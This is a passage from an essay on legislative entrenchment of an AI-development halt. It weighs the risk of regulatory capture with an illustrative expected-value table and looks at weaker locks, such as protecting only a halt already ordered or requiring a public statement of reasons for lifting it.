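Bentham's objection is also stronger for AI than for most subjects. Suppose the evaluator chosen in 2027 measures research work by lines of code. By 2029 AI might write 90% of the code while people still choose every experiment and judge every result. The certificate would then arrive well before the danger the drafters had in mind, and a clause that blocked amendments would stop the legislature from correcting the measure. It is just as possible that a developer's models would choose all the experiments while the official figure stayed at 70%, and the same clause would then stop the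 legislature from lowering the threshold.

*Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that when opinion keeps moving in one direction, entrenched law becomes as unstable as ordinary law and less popular, because entrenchment lets the law change only in small steps.

Supporters of a halt should worry most about who else could use a lock. Suppose a majority that opposes AI regulation passes this:

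*No federal or state body may restrict the training of AI models. No bill to repeal or amend this section may become law unless two thirds of all members of each House have voted for it.*

Anyone who thinks that 218 members may lock in a halt has to accept that 218 members may also lock in this ban. The right-to-compute measures in Montana and New Hampshire suggest that the idea has supporters. Elster's 51% majority suggests that people who expect to lose support would be keenest to use a lock, because they have the most to gain from it. If public support for pausing AI development lasts, opponents of regulation have more reason than its supporters to act quickly.

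Posner and Vermeule answer fears of this kind by pointing out that a reckless majority can already do lasting damage by ordinary means, such as giving away the treasury or abolishing the army. That is true, but it is a poor reason to give such a majority another way to do lasting damage. The ban would do the most harm in an emergency, when the government might need to act within days but would first need a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

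### A calculation

Whether binding is worth it depends heavily on what the later majority is like. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that when the certificate arrives, there is an even chance that the danger is real. A halt is then worth 60 to the public if it is real and costs 20 if it is not. The later majority may be one of three kinds:

- An informed majority knows whether the danger is real and keeps the halt only if it is.
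- A captured majority does what the developer wants and always repeals.
- Any other majority leaves the statute alone.

If the statute binds, the halt always happens and is worth (60 − 20) ÷ 2 = 20 on average. An informed majority that is free to choose would do better, because it gets the 60 half the time and never pays the 20, for an average of 30. A captured majority gets 0. Binding therefore loses 10 if the majority is informed, gains 20 if it is captured and makes no difference otherwise:

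*gain from binding = 20 × chance of capture − 10 × chance of being informed*

A poorly chosen measure changes the result. Suppose the danger is real in only 30% of the cases the evaluator certifies. Always halting is then worth 18 − 14 = 4, while an informed majority would get 18. Binding now gains only 4 if the majority is captured and loses 14 if it is informed.

| Chance informed | Chance captured | Gain from binding, good measure | Gain from binding, poor measure |
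|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | −2 | −7.6 |
| 40% | 40% | +4 | −4 |
| 20% | 60% | +10 | −0.4 |

With the good measure, binding is worthwhile when capture is more than half as likely as an informed majority. With the poor measure, it is not worthwhile in any of the three rows, even when capture is three times as likely as an informed majority.

The size of the possible disaster matters even more. If a justified halt is worth 600 instead of 60, binding gains almost 25 in the top row even with the poor measure. People who expect a catastrophe and people who don't will therefore disagree about binding even if they agree about everything else in the table. A possible disaster can also weaken the case for binding, because the loss from an unnecessary halt would be far greater than 20 if the halt let a careless rival build the dangerous system first.

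The three kinds of majority are also harder to tell apart than the table implies. The people who know best whether the evaluator's figure is right work for the developer and have the most to gain from repeal, so a majority that listens to them may be both informed and captured. Pelc's essay *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), which shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Legislators who receive a developer's report on day three face much the same problem.

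### Shorter and weaker locks

A legislature could bind its successors for a limited time, a middle course between no protection and a permanent two-thirds rule. Eule mentions an ancient example, Solon's command that Athens leave its constitution unchanged for a hundred years. A modern drafter might choose two years, which would cover the period before the duties begin, when Colorado and the European Union both revised their AI laws. But a two-year rule could easily expire before the first certificate.

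A better-aimed version would protect only a halt that has already begun:

*No repeal or amendment of this Act shortens a halt that the regulator has already ordered, unless the evaluator withdraws the certificate.*

This is close to the delay that Waldron suggests. A majority could repeal the statute at any time before the order, when members can study the evidence without a training run on hold. After the order, it could prevent future halts but would have to let the current one finish. If the halt was a mistake, the public would bear its effects for at most 90 days, and the evaluator could end it sooner by admitting an error. The clause would encourage developers to lobby earlier, but this is acceptable because legislators would then have time to hear the other side. Eule would still object if an election fell within the 90 days, though a three-month restriction takes very little power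 from voters. Legally, the clause would be no stronger than the rest of the statute, and a later Act could override it in plain words.

Another option is to allow officials to lift the halt only in public and for stated reasons. Before they could do so, the regulator would have to publish the grounds, the evaluator would have to respond to them, and each chamber would have to hold a recorded vote. This rule would mostly burden a captured majority, which would have to defend its decision against the evaluator's figures. An informed majority would have reasons to give, so it would lose a few days at most.

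Such a rule would mainly restrain the executive. The US Constitution already lets one fifth of the members present in either chamber demand a recorded vote, so Congress would seldom repeal the halt without one. A president who declined to enforce the halt, as happened with the TikTok ban, would be breaking an explicit rule about how to suspend it, which might make the decision harder to defend even if no court intervened.

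A duty to give reasons is weak if nobody has to find them convincing. Britain's aid law requires ministers to explain a missed target to Parliament, and they have cut aid anyway. "A foreign rival is ahead" would satisfy almost any clause requiring reasons. The evaluator's answer therefore matters more than the official explanation, because it gives opponents something specific to cite. If the regulator claims a rival is three weeks ahead, the evaluator can publish what it knows about that rival before members vote.
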